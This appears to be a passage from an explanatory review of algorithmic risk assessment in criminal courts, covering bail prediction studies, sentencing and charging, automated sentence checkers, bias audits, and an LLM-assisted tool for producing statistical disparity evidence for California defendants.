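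A tool can also fail when it is used in a new place. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment used cases from across the United States, but Kapoor and colleagues cite a finding that violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was one-tenth as common as in those data. If that gap were the same at every score, a score that meant a 10 percent risk nationally would mean a 1 percent risk there.

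AI has improved enormously since 2023, but even a better model can't use facts that nobody recorded or events that haven't happened yet. A stronger argument for using these tools is that judges face the same uncertainty. If a tool is wrong about 35 people in 100 and a judge alone is wrong about 40, the tool helps. This is a good argument when somebody has to make a prediction, as at bail. At sentencing, a court can often sentence the person for the offence alone. Low accuracy is then a reason to leave risk out of the sentence, even if the tool predicts better than the judge.

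Charge classification involves no forecast, so this limit doesn't apply to it. But Kapoor and colleagues say that a model that imitates legal decisions should ideally have the same information as the person who decides. Classifiers that receive only a court's summary of the facts don't meet this condition.

### Prediction or help

Some defendants miss court only because they are confused about the date. Kapoor and colleagues note that text messages and clearer summonses can greatly reduce missed court dates. A court that treats a defendant's chance of missing court as fixed may jail someone who would have appeared after a text message reminder.

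Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, think the argument about bias and accuracy misses this larger question of purpose. A court can use a score built from age and criminal record to decide whom not to release, but not to learn what would make release safer. The paper traces a shift in purpose from the 1920s, when clinicians assessed offenders to choose treatment, to the 1970s, when faith in rehabilitation collapsed and statistical scores based on fixed facts took over. Later tools added factors that can change, such as employment and drug use. Barabas and colleagues link the turn to prediction with the rise in American imprisonment, but harsher sentencing policies arrived in the same period, so the timing alone can't show that the scores contributed.

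Finding the people at highest risk is also a different task from finding the people whom help would benefit most. In this invented example, a court can send reminders to only one of two groups:

| | Missed dates without reminders | Missed dates with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 high-risk people | 60 | 55 |
| 100 medium-risk people | 30 | 15 |

A court using a risk score would send the reminders to the first group and prevent 5 missed court dates, although sending them to the second group would prevent 15. The court needs to compare people who got reminders with similar people who didn't to find this out. Barabas and colleagues therefore want researchers to use machine learning to identify possible causes of crime, then test them with causal methods.

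Defenders of risk tools can reply that many such tools already guide treatment and supervision. Barabas and colleagues agree, but object that these tools still rely on regression, which finds correlations that may not be causal. When one tool assesses both needs and risk, unemployment may qualify someone for job training but also raise the risk score that a sentencing judge sees. Courts could avoid this by keeping the needs assessment out of the sentencing file.

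### What better ranking could achieve at bail

Judges also fall well short of the ideal. A working paper by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and others reports that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assigned the cases at random. Judges also use less information than they say they do. In one bail experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

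But a consistent rule can still be unfair. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a rigid bail schedule for misdemeanours that tied release to ability to pay. The schedule was as consistent as any formula, and it kept large numbers of poor people in jail.

The strongest case for prediction comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study. They trained a model made of many small decision trees and simulated what would happen if it decided whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the real judges released people with a 75 percent predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges detained extra people from across the whole risk range, rather than mainly the riskiest of those remaining. Judges were most likely to release a high-risk person whose current charge was minor.

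An invented example shows how much a better ranking can matter. Of 100 defendants, 20 have a 60 percent chance of missing court and 80 have a 10 percent chance.

| | High-risk people detained | Low-risk people detained | Expected missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Model, same number detained | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Model, about as many missed dates | 14 | 0 | 11.6 |

A court that uses the better ranking can have fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail. The New York simulation offered the same choice, with up to 24.7 percent less "crime" (mostly failure to appear in court) or up to 41.9 percent less jailing. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* adds that Black and Hispanic defendants, who account for nearly 90 percent of jail spells, would benefit most from the reduction in detentions.

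These gains come from simulations in which the model's recommendations become the decisions. In Dane County, where the judge was free to ignore a much simpler tool, the number of errors didn't change significantly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe Rambachan's 2024 reanalysis of the New York data, which estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide only where those mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every case to judges. Letting it decide every case was better or worse depending on how one weighs detention against misconduct. The reanalysis therefore supports a narrower use of algorithms than the simulated gains suggest.

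### From bail to sentencing and charging

The New York result depends on two features of bail. Under the law there, judges were to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest, so the model predicted what the judges were supposed to assess. Courts also record missed court dates however heavily police patrol the defendant's street, so a missed court date is a more reliable outcome than an arrest.

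A sentencing judge also has to consider what the person deserves and whether the sentence will deter others. A habitual shoplifter may be almost certain to reoffend and a murderer very unlikely to, but hardly anyone would give the shoplifter the longer sentence. When judges depart from the predicted risk, as Virginia's judges did in being lenient towards young people, they aren't necessarily making a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem.

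Some of the argument carries over to decisions where sentencing law asks about risk, such as Virginia's diversion of low-risk people from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report Stevenson and Doleac's tentative simulation of what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but slightly more people would have reoffended. A legislature might reasonably accept that trade-off, but the New York simulation projected less jailing with no increase in crime. The Virginia estimate also assumes that the people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

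The evidence of inconsistency applies to sentencing as well, but it doesn't follow that a model should choose the sentence. If two judges give 8 and 20 months for the same theft, they can't both be following the same standard, but no prediction of reoffending can show which judge is right.

Risk is even less relevant to the choice of charge, which depends on what the evidence proves. At most, a risk score could help a prosecutor decide whether to send someone to a treatment programme instead of prosecuting a minor offence. If a prosecutor used the score to choose a more serious charge and the sentencing judge then saw it too, the person would be punished twice for the same prediction.

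### Checking sentences instead of choosing them

Chen and colleagues' idea of an anonymous checker avoids several objections, since a judge has already sentenced the person for what they did and can explain why. But the checker's predictions are often inaccurate. If it flagged every sentence that its prediction missed by more than 20 percent, it would flag about 574 of every 1,000. Even if 20 of the 1,000 sentences were out of line and the checker caught all of them, fewer than 4 percent of its warnings would be useful, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore them.

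A wider margin would produce fewer warnings, but it wouldn't help with a bias that all the judges share. If courts routinely gave people from the countryside an extra three months, a model trained on those sentences would include the extra months in its predictions, so a judge who left them out might get a warning.

Narrower checks are more promising. Kapoor and colleagues approve of a tool at the US Social Security Administration that can flag a benefits denial that fails to address one of the applicant's medical claims. All the information the tool needs is in the claim and the decision, and a person can quickly confirm the mistake. A criminal court could similarly check whether a sentence exceeds the legal maximum, or whether the judgment overlooks a confession that the law treats as a reason for leniency.

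Detecting shared bias requires comparing groups of cases. Williams and Kolter's model treats each judge as weighing the harm of cash bail against the harm of a missed court date. A judge might, for example, act as if cash bail were justified above a 30 percent risk of a missed court date for white defendants but above a 20 percent risk for Black defendants. The model describes the judge's behaviour and does not recommend a decision for the next defendant. Its weakness is that the judge may have known something relevant that is missing from the data.

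Such audits also need legal permission. Leins and colleagues report that France has made it illegal to analyse judges' decisions by algorithm, punishable by up to five years in prison. Such a ban protects judges from pressure, but makes it harder for defendants to find out whether a judge treats people like them more harshly.

### Statistical evidence for defendants

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required defendants to prove intentional discrimination in their own case, so statistics about the whole system were not enough. But California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use such statistics to argue that prosecutors in their county sought more serious charges against them than in similar cases, or that the court imposed a more severe sentence.

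Few defendants can afford a statistician. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) presents Redo.io, a free platform with 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer chooses a county, an offence and a comparison group. Ordinary software then does the calculations, because language models often get statistics wrong, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes up the results.

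One of the calculations is the *odds ratio*. If 30 of 100 Black prisoners and 20 of 100 white prisoners got a certain kind of sentence, the odds ratio is (30 × 80) / (70 × 20) = 1.71. The *relative risk*, which is the ratio of the two shares, is 30% / 20% = 1.5. A lawyer who confused the two would overstate the disparity. Small samples can also mislead. One report compared Mexican and white prisoners on property crimes and found an odds ratio of 1.89, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 4.55, so the data were also compatible with no disparity.

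Komarla had people with training in statistics grade 30 of these reports on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini graded them as well.

| What the report should do | Human graders | GPT-5-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute disparities to the system, not to a group's inherent criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explain the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Reconcile results from different methods | 0.78 | 0.69 |
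| Explain what the sample size means for the odds ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| **Overall** | **0.76** | **0.71** |

The prompt told the model to attribute disparities to systemic factors, so the perfect score shows only that it followed the instruction. Differences in sentences could also come from differences between the cases that aren't in the records. The low score on sample size is a practical problem because a prosecutor's expert is likely to attack that weakness. Komarla says a lawyer must review each report before filing it.

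Most objections to deployment are weaker for these reports, because they make no forecast about the defendant and are meant to expose past practice. They also fit Valvoda and colleagues' preference for tools that help lawyers, since the other side can answer the argument and a judge still decides.

Missing data remain a serious problem, because the records cover only people who went to prison. If courts gave white defendants probation for minor robberies but sent Black defendants to prison for them, the prison records would include white people only for serious robberies and Black people for both kinds. Average sentences could then be equal, and the report would show no bias. Leins and colleagues' concern about privacy also applies, because the people in the 95,000 records didn't choose to have their data used for comparison.

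The tension between group statistics and individual cases also remains, although it now works against the defendant. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a full hearing. In two, the courts rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct.
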